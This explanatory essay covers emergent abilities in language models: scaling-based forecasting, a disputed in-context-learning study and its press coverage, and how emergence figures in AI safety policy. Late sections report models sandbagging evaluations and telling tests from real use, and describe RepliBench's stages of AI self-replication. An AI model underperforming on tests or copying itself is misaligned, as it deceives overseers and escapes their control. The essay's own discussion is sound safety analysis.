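Scores on multiple-choice tests have been hard to forecast, even though the probability that models give the correct answer often improves smoothly with scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the difficulty to how models divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 will get the question right if it gives each of the others 0.2, but not if it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option.

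The probabilities of right and wrong options also tend to rise together as models grow, because larger models are better at identifying plausible answers. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.002 to the correct option and 0.001 to the most likely wrong one, while a larger model assigns them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model answers incorrectly where the small one was right, even though it gives the correct option 150 times the probability.

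Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely scores on individual questions tracked training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability on all the options, and was lower still for accuracy. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options can change the result on one question without an opposite change elsewhere to cancel it.

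The Brier score, which the 2023 paper had used to smooth out LaMDA's jumps, didn't restore the link with compute either. All three researchers who had called emergent abilities a mirage in 2023 also worked on the 2024 paper, which explained why test scores were still hard to predict. The two papers don't contradict each other, since a curve can be smooth and still hard to extend. But the 2024 paper is hard to reconcile with Koyejo's remark that the transition is much more predictable than people think.

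One proposal is to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of the right and wrong options rise together, which gives some hope, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Whether this method can forecast accuracy was left for later work.

### How reliable forecasts are now

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, partly because researchers are testing different things. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good forecasts. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was noisy, showed no trend or jumped.

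Results on the same task could also differ between research groups. On a set of common-sense questions, one group's models improved steadily while another's went up and down, though the groups had used some of the same training data. Their experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data looked better. So a developer can't assume that a scaling law from someone else's experiment will hold in their own.

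Krajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that test scores can be forecast reliably. They fit a power law directly from training compute to the logarithm of accuracy, without using loss, and keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed. With models of up to 17 billion parameters, they predicted results for training budgets 6.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, use loss as an intermediate step and report errors within 10% on most benchmarks for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

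Both methods use only scores from models that already perform above chance. Their results are good evidence that scores become fairly predictable once an ability has started to improve, but the methods can't forecast when it will start. Lourie and colleagues counted every kind of task, including those that no simple curve fits, so their greater pessimism isn't surprising.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the records of many training runs and predicts how a model's accuracy will continue. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for an S-shaped curve. But the network needs the model's earlier scores, and an average over 66 tasks could easily hide a large error on a task where accuracy jumps.

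Forecasts of loss have been much more accurate than forecasts of abilities. Marin, a project that trains language models openly, registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, it predicted the final loss to within 0.2% from models that used 300 times less compute. In May 2026, Percy Liang reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had registered a loss of 2.252 for another large model before training it. The model's actual loss was lower, which is a better result but strictly a forecasting error.

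Marin also forecasts Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. It first predicts a smooth measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then uses other organizations' models to convert this into accuracy. It needs those models because Delphi's own accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations. Marin's description gives the error for the loss forecast but not for the score forecasts.

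### Giving small models hints

The best results so far in forecasting abilities that small models seem to lack come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026). The Stanford University team makes a test easier by revealing part of the solution, so that small models get some answers right. One version shows the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token.

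More help turns out to have much the same effect on accuracy as more scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fit one formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute or parameters, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor that keeps accuracy flat until the rise begins, L and A set the lower and upper ends of the curve, and the β's are fitted constants. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, they enter the model's size and set H to zero.

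The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ operations, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast based on Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations came within 3 points of that score, across the same factor of 1,000 in compute as OpenAI's coding forecast. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low after models with a tenth of the largest model's compute were added.

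Ordinary curves can also forecast scores that are too high. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, it predicted nearly 100% on competition mathematics for a model that got 12%. Two scores near zero provide almost no information about how steep the rise will be. With hints, the forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points. Across Delphi and four series of instruction-tuned models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

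The method's success on Delphi depended on training several copies of most models with different random seeds. With only one copy of most, the average error for the version with the stronger model rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which fits Zhao's finding that a single run can mislead. On Delphi, the two versions that use only a written solution missed in opposite directions when the gap in compute was more than tenfold, and van Adrichem and colleagues got good forecasts by averaging them. Their main comparison leaves out families in which even the largest model scored zero. Including those families would help check for false alarms, since a developer doesn't know beforehand whether the next model will succeed.

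Hints also require a correct worked solution, which is easy to get for school mathematics and much harder to get for a task that nobody has solved. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest using part of a successful attempt as the hint in tests of agents, but they haven't tried this on dangerous abilities. They also tested their forecasts on models that already existed. In 2023, OpenAI said it hoped that registering forecasts of many capabilities before training would become a common goal, but hinting has not yet been tested this way.

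## The in-context learning study and the "no existential threat" headlines

Schaeffer and colleagues had traced the jumps to how researchers score answers. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), a team from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath, looked at the prompt instead. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, they concluded that the abilities "are not truly emergent" and come from a combination of in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt), memory (facts the model has kept from its training text) and linguistic knowledge (such as grammar).

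The team posted a first version of the paper in September 2023 and presented the final one in August 2024 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference. By then the press was covering it as a story about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

### Taking away the examples

Wei and colleagues had taken most of their evidence from few-shot prompts, so good scores could have come partly from the examples in the prompts. To find out what models could do without examples, Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had called emergent. The first version of their paper covered 18 models with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters, and the published version covered 20, according to *Study*, a German news report from heise online. The models came from the GPT, T5 (Google), LLaMA (Meta) and Falcon families. A Microsoft grant let Lu and colleagues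 experiment extensively with OpenAI's models.

Lu and colleagues also had to separate out the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks, some of which may resemble the test. They give the example of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It may become excellent at this, but that would not show that it had learned to reason in general. The cleanest test of an untrained ability therefore uses a base model, which has had no training after pre-training, and a prompt with no examples.

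Under those conditions, only 2 of the 14 tasks still showed emergence. Berti and colleagues identify them as Hindu Knowledge, which a model can answer from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests linguistic knowledge. On the other 12, the models did little better than guessing. Strict scoring probably doesn't explain the low scores, because Lu's team used a form of accuracy that accepts correct answers that are worded differently.

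But a base model can fail without examples because it can't do the task or because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request to do it. Examples help with both problems. The experiment is good evidence that these models needed examples to perform well, but much weaker evidence that they lacked the underlying ability.

GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't fit the explanation well either. The original GPT-3, a base model, got about a third of three-digit additions right without any examples, and OpenAI had searched the training data and largely ruled out memorized answers. None of the three ingredients accounts for this result, unless adding counts as linguistic knowledge.

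### "Implicit" in-context learning

Instruction-tuned models solve many tasks without examples, which looks like a problem for the theory. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into the form that in-context learning needs. They call this implicit in-context learning. Given 920,214 × 2,939, for instance, the model might in effect supply itself with a few other multiplications and their answers, then continue the pattern. The researchers don't claim that a model literally does this, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

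Both sample multiplications in the illustration are correct, but neither contains the answer to the question, which is 2,704,508,946. A model can infer from the examples that it should multiply, but it still has to do the multiplication, and the theory leaves that step out.

To choose between implicit in-context learning and what they call emergent reasoning, they compared two very different models. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, was given no examples in its prompts, while a GPT model without instruction tuning was given examples. They argued that the models probably wouldn't succeed on the same tasks if they were reasoning, but that their successes should overlap a lot if both relied on in-context learning. They found that the two models' successes did overlap.

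The overlap is weak evidence for Lu's theory because some tasks are easier than others. Two pupils who can both reason will tend to get the same easy questions right, and so will two pupils who are both copying a pattern. The overlap would favor the theory only if it were larger than differences in difficulty alone would produce.

Lu and colleagues also argue that a model with real reasoning abilities wouldn't hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently) or need carefully worded prompts. But people who can reason also misremember facts and misread badly worded questions, so neither weakness rules out reasoning. Lu and colleagues couldn't test GPT-4, a newer model, because OpenAI hadn't released its base version. They used this argument to guess that their findings would hold for it too, since it hallucinated and sometimes contradicted itself.

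Three of the five researchers later ran a better experiment, reported in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models themselves, so they knew which tasks each had been tuned on. They started from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. Across tasks, the instruction-tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the base models given examples. Without examples, the base models scored close to chance.

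Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained some models to write their own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This comes closer to testing the idea of implicit in-context learning, though they acknowledge that a model's answer may not depend on the examples it has written.

They conclude that pre-training data limits what an instruction-tuned model can do, just as it limits a base model. The correlation supports the weaker claim that instruction tuning mostly draws on abilities already in the base model, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Two versions of the same model will usually do worse on the same tasks, and no model in the study had more than 13 billion parameters.

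### Does in-context learning explain an ability away?

Even if Lu and colleagues are right that the models needed examples for nearly all the tasks, Wei and colleagues could keep their main claim, because their definition of a few-shot task already included examples. Small models received the same examples as large ones and still failed. On Word in Context, GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM all received a solved example, but only the largest PaLM model beat chance, so the example alone can't explain the difference.

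The two teams partly use different meanings of "emergent". Lu's team mainly asked whether a model has an ability that nobody trained it for or showed it how to use, while Wei's team compared small models with large ones. An ability can depend entirely on in-context learning and still appear suddenly as models grow. Even if the theory is right, researchers would still need to explain why larger models can do more with the same examples.

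*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives a later answer from Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath who worked on the original study, and two other researchers. They say that in-context learning becomes "more powerful" as models grow, until it reaches a critical point where a model can solve a particular task. As support, they cite Niu and colleagues' finding that in-context learning in the Pythia models got stronger with more training and more parameters. Krakauer and colleagues describe this as an argument about a predictable increase in the ability.

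This answer is very close to the definition it is supposed to replace, because an ability that appears once a model passes a critical point is absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. In-context learning might well improve predictably on average, but so does loss, and developers still struggle to predict from loss when a particular ability will appear. To make the abilities predictable, someone would have to use measurements of in-context learning in small models to forecast the critical point for a task.

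There is also evidence that in-context learning doesn't simply improve with model size. On LAMBADA, a prompt with examples helped GPT-3 but hurt the smallest model. On hindsight neglect, where the examples were misleading, OpenAI's models got worse until GPT-4, which did much better.

Bonial and colleagues trace in-context learning to the simpler skill of continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the prompt. Baherwani's team at New York University found that small models can gain a skill of this kind abruptly during training. The jump happened over time within one model, not between model sizes, but it makes it harder to assume that anything built on the skill must improve gradually.

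How much in-context learning differs from reasoning is also disputed. In one of Bonial's examples, the prompt is "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and the model answers 12. It has to infer that each sum is one too high and apply the same rule to new numbers. Bonial and colleagues argue that the person who picked the examples did the important work by pointing out the generalization. But the prompt doesn't state the rule, and we would normally say that a pupil who found it had done at least a little reasoning.

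Their case that models can't go much further relies partly on old results. They compare children aged 9 to 11, who scored 0.82 on a test of spotting social blunders, with the best models in a 2023 study, versions of Flan-T5 that scored 0.4. The comparison still appears in the October 2026 version of the paper, but it doesn't show how a 2026 model would do. Their evidence from counterfactual tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, is more relevant to the theory. Models did worse on these tasks than on the familiar versions, as expected if they rely on patterns from their training data, but they still did better than chance.

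The philosopher Vladimír Havlík makes a more basic objection in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* Havlík argues that because a language model exists to turn inputs into outputs, an ability can't be credited to a special kind of input instead of the model. Inside the network, examples, instructions and questions are all patterns of activity. Havlík also finds it unclear what would count as truly emergent under Lu's theory if it excludes any improvement that depends on examples.

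The second point is the stronger one. Knowing that a model succeeds with one prompt and fails with another is useful to anyone testing it, even if the network processes both in the same way. Similarly, patients need to know if a drug works only with food, but the drug is still what treats them. Lu and colleagues found a condition under which models of the time displayed their abilities, but they didn't show that the abilities were absent.

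### From prompts to human survival

The researchers connected their findings to safety from the start. The page for their code, UKPLab's *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), still has the first abstract, in which they wrote that the lack of evidence for emergent reasoning in language models helps in "alleviating safety concerns regarding their use." In the published abstract, they dropped this claim and ended by saying that people shouldn't overestimate what the models can do.

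On their summary page, though, Lu and colleagues went further than either abstract. They wrote that their work shows people can deploy these models without worrying about "latent hazardous abilities and the prospect of an existential threat." The researchers themselves extended a claim about prompting into a claim about human survival, and journalists later removed some of the qualifications.

The argument is that models show no reasoning abilities without examples or instructions, so they do only what a prompt directs. It concludes that users control them and that a system users control won't threaten humanity. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a blog post for policymakers, Tayyar Madabushi supports the claim about control by saying that following examples requires explicit and clear instructions, and that this implies a lack of autonomy.

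Even if the experiments were flawless, this wouldn't follow. Someone who controls a model can ask it for something dangerous, and an ability that appears only with the right prompt is still available to anyone who finds that prompt. If a few examples are enough to bring it out, it may be easier to misuse than an ability that requires further training. Developers could also miss it if they never try the prompt that works, just as the makers of AI Dungeon didn't know what their players would get GPT-3 to discuss.

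Someone can also give a model a goal without spelling out the steps, and the danger may lie in the steps it chooses. The experiments measured success on 22 short tasks and didn't examine how a model behaves when it is given a goal and acts over many steps.

### Two press releases and their headlines

The two universities publicized the ACL paper in August 2024 in different terms. The release from Germany's TU Darmstadt, *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024), reported no evidence that language models were developing general intelligent behavior and made no claim about human survival. It quoted Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, as saying "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all." She said that the evidence didn't support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills linked to specific threats, and that research should focus on other risks, such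 as fake news.

The University of Bath's release (2024) opened by saying that language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity." It also called them "inherently controllable, predictable and safe." None of these claims appears in the paper's abstract. The release quoted Tayyar Madabushi as saying that it would be premature to regulate AI based on existential threats, and that the tests had clearly demonstrated the absence of complex reasoning, which is a stronger claim than Darmstadt's "no evidence." It included Gurevych's caveat only at the very end.

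"Predictable" is the least justified of the three adjectives. Lu and colleagues explained abilities that researchers had already observed, and the published summary of their work doesn't mention predicting a new one. The year before, Stanford had similarly overreached in publicizing the metric argument, using a study of scoring to assure readers that we would see general AI coming.

Most of the English-language coverage followed Bath:

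- GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* said that models can't "grow smart enough to kill us all" and left out Gurevych's caveat, though it did list other risks.
- The Engineer's *New study says AI poses no existential threat to humanity* widened the claim from language models to AI in its headline and told readers that what looks like reasoning is simply in-context learning.
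- Inquirer.net's *AI systems are not a catastrophic threat to humans* repeated that language models can operate without safety concerns.
- New Atlas presented "controllable, predictable and safe" as the study's own words and compared fears about AI to the plot of a 1970 film about a supercomputer that takes over the world.
- ScienceAlert told its readers that "we have nothing to fear from LLMs on their own", but quoted Gurevych's caveat in full.

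Heise online's report drew on Darmstadt's release and was more careful. Its headline said only that language models were still a long way from human thinking, and it reported that the team didn't want to rule out a threat from AI. It also gave the number of models and tasks and explained both of the study's hypotheses, so readers could see that the conclusion came from tests of particular models.

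The headlines therefore differed largely because the universities' press releases did. A journalist who read only Bath's release would have had good reason to write that AI poses no existential threat, because it opened with almost exactly that claim about language models.

### The forecast about complex reasoning

Bath's release also predicted that larger language models would probably write more sophisticated language and follow detailed prompts better, but that they were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills."

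The forecast failed. Berti and colleagues already question whether Lu's findings apply to newer models, noting that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, better than human experts. The clearest counterexample came on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody had known whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down, and the system proved that it can. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

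About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). There was no worked solution for them to imitate. Any reasonable definition of complex reasoning would probably include this.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but controversial. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects who deserves credit for the idea, but completing the proof from a good idea still took a great deal of reasoning.

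In its release, Bath told the public what would become of language models. People who relied on it to judge future risks would have been wrong whether the change that mattered was the models' growth or the new ways developers have since found to train and use them. On their summary page, the researchers make a narrower claim, that "merely" increasing model size is unlikely to produce emergent reasoning. The Navier–Stokes proof can't test that claim, because the system behind it differs from GPT-3 in much more than size.

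The proof doesn't settle the paper's narrower claim about how models available in 2023 solved a particular set of tasks. GPT-3 may have depended on in-context learning for nearly all of them, whatever a much later system can do. The agents also had a problem to work on, so their success doesn't show that a model will set itself goals without a prompt. To test the narrower claim, researchers would have to run experiments on the older models, for example to see whether they could do the tasks without examples once a clearer prompt or a little fine-tuning had shown them what to do.

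Bonial and colleagues now limit their theory to text-only language models and exclude agents and models that use tools, which they say can have materially different abilities. This protects the theory from a counterexample like the Navier–Stokes proof, but the theory can't support a general assurance about AI because it no longer covers systems that plan and act over many steps.

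## Emergence in safety warnings and policy

People were using emergent abilities to argue that language models posed an existential threat long before the University of Bath told the public that they did not. They argued, as Ganguli and colleagues had in 2022, that a harmful ability that appears without warning leaves nobody time to prepare. A 2023 open letter signed by tens of thousands of people included the phrase "emergent capabilities".

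### The pause letter and its footnotes

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other AI experts, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute lists 31,810 signatures.

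The letter described the pause as a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities." None of its five notes supports this phrase, and it doesn't cite Wei and colleagues or Ganguli and colleagues. The closest source it cites is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, but it does so for a different claim, that AI is becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. That report is mixed evidence for unpredictability, because OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss and much of its coding performance, but not its recovery on hindsight neglect.

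Another note lists 12 works on the risks of AI, starting with a paper co-written by Emily Bender. A few weeks later, Bender criticized this kind of talk about emergence.

The institute's case for a pause doesn't depend on the missing citation. Its main argument was that developers should train more powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good, and they could lack that confidence even if every ability improved smoothly. But the letter presents emergence as an established fact without defining it. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* defined it as unpredictable properties that arise from interactions within large complex systems. This is the older meaning from the natural sciences, which doesn't refer to model size or sudden jumps.

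Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) said that general-purpose AI systems have "unexpected (and often unknown) emergent capabilities" and did cite a source, Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, which had come out after the letter. The institute recommended that independent auditors test and certify such systems before release, and that governments require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power.

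Regulating by compute is in some tension with calling abilities unpredictable. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute called training compute a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. These positions are compatible if compute predicts overall performance but not particular skills, as Ganguli and colleagues had argued. A regulator could then use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to predict what the examination will find. The threshold also can't mark where a given ability appears, since better data or training can produce that ability in a smaller model.

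### What governments and their advisers wrote

*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) uses this worry to argue for testing. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities arise unpredictably and developers fail to notice them. Rules that don't require enough testing before release may therefore fail to keep dangerous models off the market. The paper includes a figure of abilities that seem to emerge suddenly and an appendix on the critics.

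But much of its argument doesn't depend on that figure. Users keep finding abilities and failures that developers missed, and changes made after release can add new abilities. Both would be good reasons to test models thoroughly even if every jump on a scaling curve came from harsh scoring.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, covers the dispute in a few sentences and has no glossary entry for emergence. It describes models that showed no sign of improvement before a certain scale and then improved suddenly, citing Wei and colleagues. It calls the interpretation of these examples "contested", citing Schaeffer and colleagues, but doesn't explain their argument about scoring. It then says that in any case nobody can reliably predict which specific new abilities a model will gain from more compute and data.

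This is a reasonable way to handle the dispute, because a curve can be smooth and still be hard to forecast. But readers would have had to look up the paper in the footnote to learn why the examples were contested. The UK government also cited the first version of Lu's study of in-context learning as evidence that models solve complex problems with overly simple shortcuts, but didn't mention the study's conclusions about emergence.

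The discussion paper set no thresholds and described safety testing as ad hoc, with no established standards. It warned that a model may be more capable than its tests indicate, since better prompts, tools or fine-tuning can improve it cheaply after training. A companion document, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, listed practices that leading companies could adopt. One was responsible capability scaling, in which a developer decides in advance what safeguards each level of ability will require. Sudden jumps in ability are a particular problem for this approach because a model could pass one or more levels between tests.

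In April 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the fullest explanation for policymakers, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: An Explainer*. It distinguishes two meanings of "emergent". In the sense used for complex systems, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because programmers specify how the network learns, not what it learns. Wei and colleagues popularized the newer sense in 2022.

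CSET clearly explains the metric argument and the objection that partial success may be useless in practice. But it goes too far when it says that Schaeffer and colleagues could use their smooth score to "directly predict" the sudden changes. CSET later notes that researchers devised the smooth scores only after seeing the jumps.

CSET's best contribution is to ask what a smooth score would look like for a dangerous ability. In an experiment by the RAND Corporation, groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with help from a language model and some without. The models of the time didn't seem to help. CSET thinks an easily measured score might have let researchers predict how large a model would have to be before it did help, but that devising one would not be straightforward. It also points out that the trials were completed almost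 a year after GPT-4's release. If GPT-4 had turned out to be dangerous, the public would have had access to it long before the trials showed this.

CSET's evidence on forecasting is mixed. Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting competitions with real money at stake. In 2021, the forecasters badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks a year later, but their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. With only two rounds, it's hard to tell whether the forecasters had improved or 2023 was easier to predict.

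### An example about prompting

Bengio, who was consulted on the pause letter and reviewed the UK paper, also chairs *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most widely backed of these documents. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers call the sudden jumps "emergent capabilities". They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and can't yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help. They don't mention scoring in this passage. A policymaker would learn from it that experts disagree, but not what they disagree about or what evidence might settle it.

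As an example, they say that models got sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, "rather than gradually improving at this as models scaled." This is a strange choice because the jump came from a change in the prompt, not in the size of the model. Wei and colleagues had listed a model with only 40 million parameters as able to add eight-digit numbers this way.

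The example does show that a model's abilities can change after training ends, which is a different problem for policy. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more compute to answer. They warn that this may weaken rules that use training compute to decide which developers must meet stricter requirements. The same trend would also make any forecast based on training compute less reliable, however well the forecaster understood the scaling curve.

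The 2026 report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose ineffective rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Disagreement about emergence makes the dilemma worse, because the value of waiting depends on how long before any harm the evidence will appear.

### The metric argument as reassurance

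Others concluded from the metric argument that new abilities would come with plenty of notice. CSET quotes the US House Science Committee as writing that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" the 2022 paper on emergent abilities. The committee misread Schaeffer and colleagues, who had explicitly left open whether models have emergent abilities.

Andrew Ng's 2024 letter, published by his education company DeepLearning.AI, made the more careful case, using a ten-digit combination lock to argue that developers would see deception coming. The same lock is useful for checking how much warning a smooth score gives. Suppose each digit is right with the same probability, independently of the others, and that a thief can keep trying:

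| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of opening the lock in one try | Chance of opening it within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 35% | over 99.9% |

Someone who measures per-digit accuracy will see steady progress, as Ng says. But which level is dangerous also depends on how many tries the thief gets and how much harm a failure would do, and neither is a fact about the model's skill. At a per-digit accuracy of 0.7, the lock is fairly safe from a thief who gets one try and almost useless against one who gets a hundred.

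Breaking into a computer system is often like the case with many tries, because a failed attempt may have few consequences for the attacker. Deception usually leaves less room for failure, since a bad lie can expose the liar. This favors Ng's position, because a model that deceives clumsily at first may well get caught.

Unlike the ability to add, the ability to deceive can interfere with tests of that ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models have performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model gets better at hiding what it can do, a developer's score for the hidden ability could stay flat or fall. Continued testing would then falsely reassure the developer unless they could also check that the tests worked.

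Researchers at Google DeepMind face the same problem as developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that for general abilities "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric, not its linear cousin", and that it isn't clear whether anyone can predict one from the other. It also says one of the best ways to identify new abilities is to release a model and see how people use it. That may be true of useful abilities, but the warning about a dangerous one would come after the public already had access to it.

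### Where a warning could come from

Evaluators can build a partial score for some dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark, RepliBench, for self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps itself running. RepliBench measures the necessary skills separately. In results from the third quarter of 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and to keep their access.

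Separate scores for each stage of a dangerous task give better warning than an average. A model might succeed 90% of the time at three of a task's four stages and 5% of the time at the last. Its average is 69%, but it completes the whole task less than 4% of the time. If the next model raises the last stage to 80%, the average rises only to 88%, while the chance of completing the whole task rises sixteenfold, to 58%. The score on the weakest stage gives the useful warning, but developers can track it only if they know what the stages are.

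*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using training loss as a warning sign. If researchers knew the loss at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear, developers could prepare their tests before a model reached it. But the threshold that Du and colleagues found applied only to models trained on the same kind of text. Also, the simplest way to locate a threshold is to watch a model cross it, which gives no warning to the developer whose model crosses it first. Forecasting methods that use fine-tuning or hints might avoid this problem, but nobody has yet shown that they work for dangerous abilities.

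Margaret Mitchell, who had corrected the *60 Minutes* story about Bengali, argued instead for linking what models do to the data that developers train them on, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. In the Bengali case, for example, anyone who had searched PaLM's training data beforehand would have found the Bengali text and the translations, and would have had good reason to test the model on both.

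Some evidence suggests that risk also depends on the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering this data kept models from acquiring dangerous abilities, such as knowledge about biological threats. They note that companies usually share little about their data, so outsiders can rarely check it.

A model's training data is probably a better guide to what it will know than to what it will be able to work out. When Briakou and colleagues removed the translations from the training data, the larger of their models could still translate nearly as well, so anyone relying on a list of the data's contents would have underestimated its ability.

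### From a benchmark to actual harm

People who warn about emergence sometimes mistake a jump in benchmark scores for a jump in danger. AISI points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told. The tests take place in simplified environments, whereas real computer systems have defenders.

Carrying out a biological attack is even less like answering benchmark questions. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, none of which written questions measure. If scores on such questions rose from 20% to 80% from one model size to the next, the danger might increase only slightly, because much of the knowledge might already be in textbooks. RAND's experiment was a better test because it compared people with and without access to a model, but it covered only the planning stage.

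Harm can also increase while benchmark scores stay the same. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models, so a scaling curve wouldn't have shown the problem.

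The most abrupt change might come from a new way of using an existing model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers what would happen if someone outside a company discovered a much better way to draw out the abilities of a model already in wide use. Users everywhere would suddenly gain abilities that had never gone through safety testing, even though the model's parameters had not changed.

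How closely harm follows benchmark scores depends on what else an attacker needs. CSET gives the example of models that suddenly learn to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. An attacker may already have a computer and a target and lack only this skill. A jump in the skill could then lead to a jump in harm within days, so early warning would be most useful for abilities of this kind.

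## Jumps and steady trends in frontier models

Between March and November 2026, the progress of the best AI models looked like a leap on one test but a somewhat faster climb on a broader index. The top score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, rose from under 1% to 79%, or to 100% with a setup adapted to the model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, rose about 15 points, compared with the nine or ten expected from its earlier trend.

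### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, to measure how efficiently AI learns something new compared with people. Each game takes place on a grid of colored cells and allows only a few kinds of move. Nobody tells the player what the moves do or how to win. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished every level the first time they saw the game.

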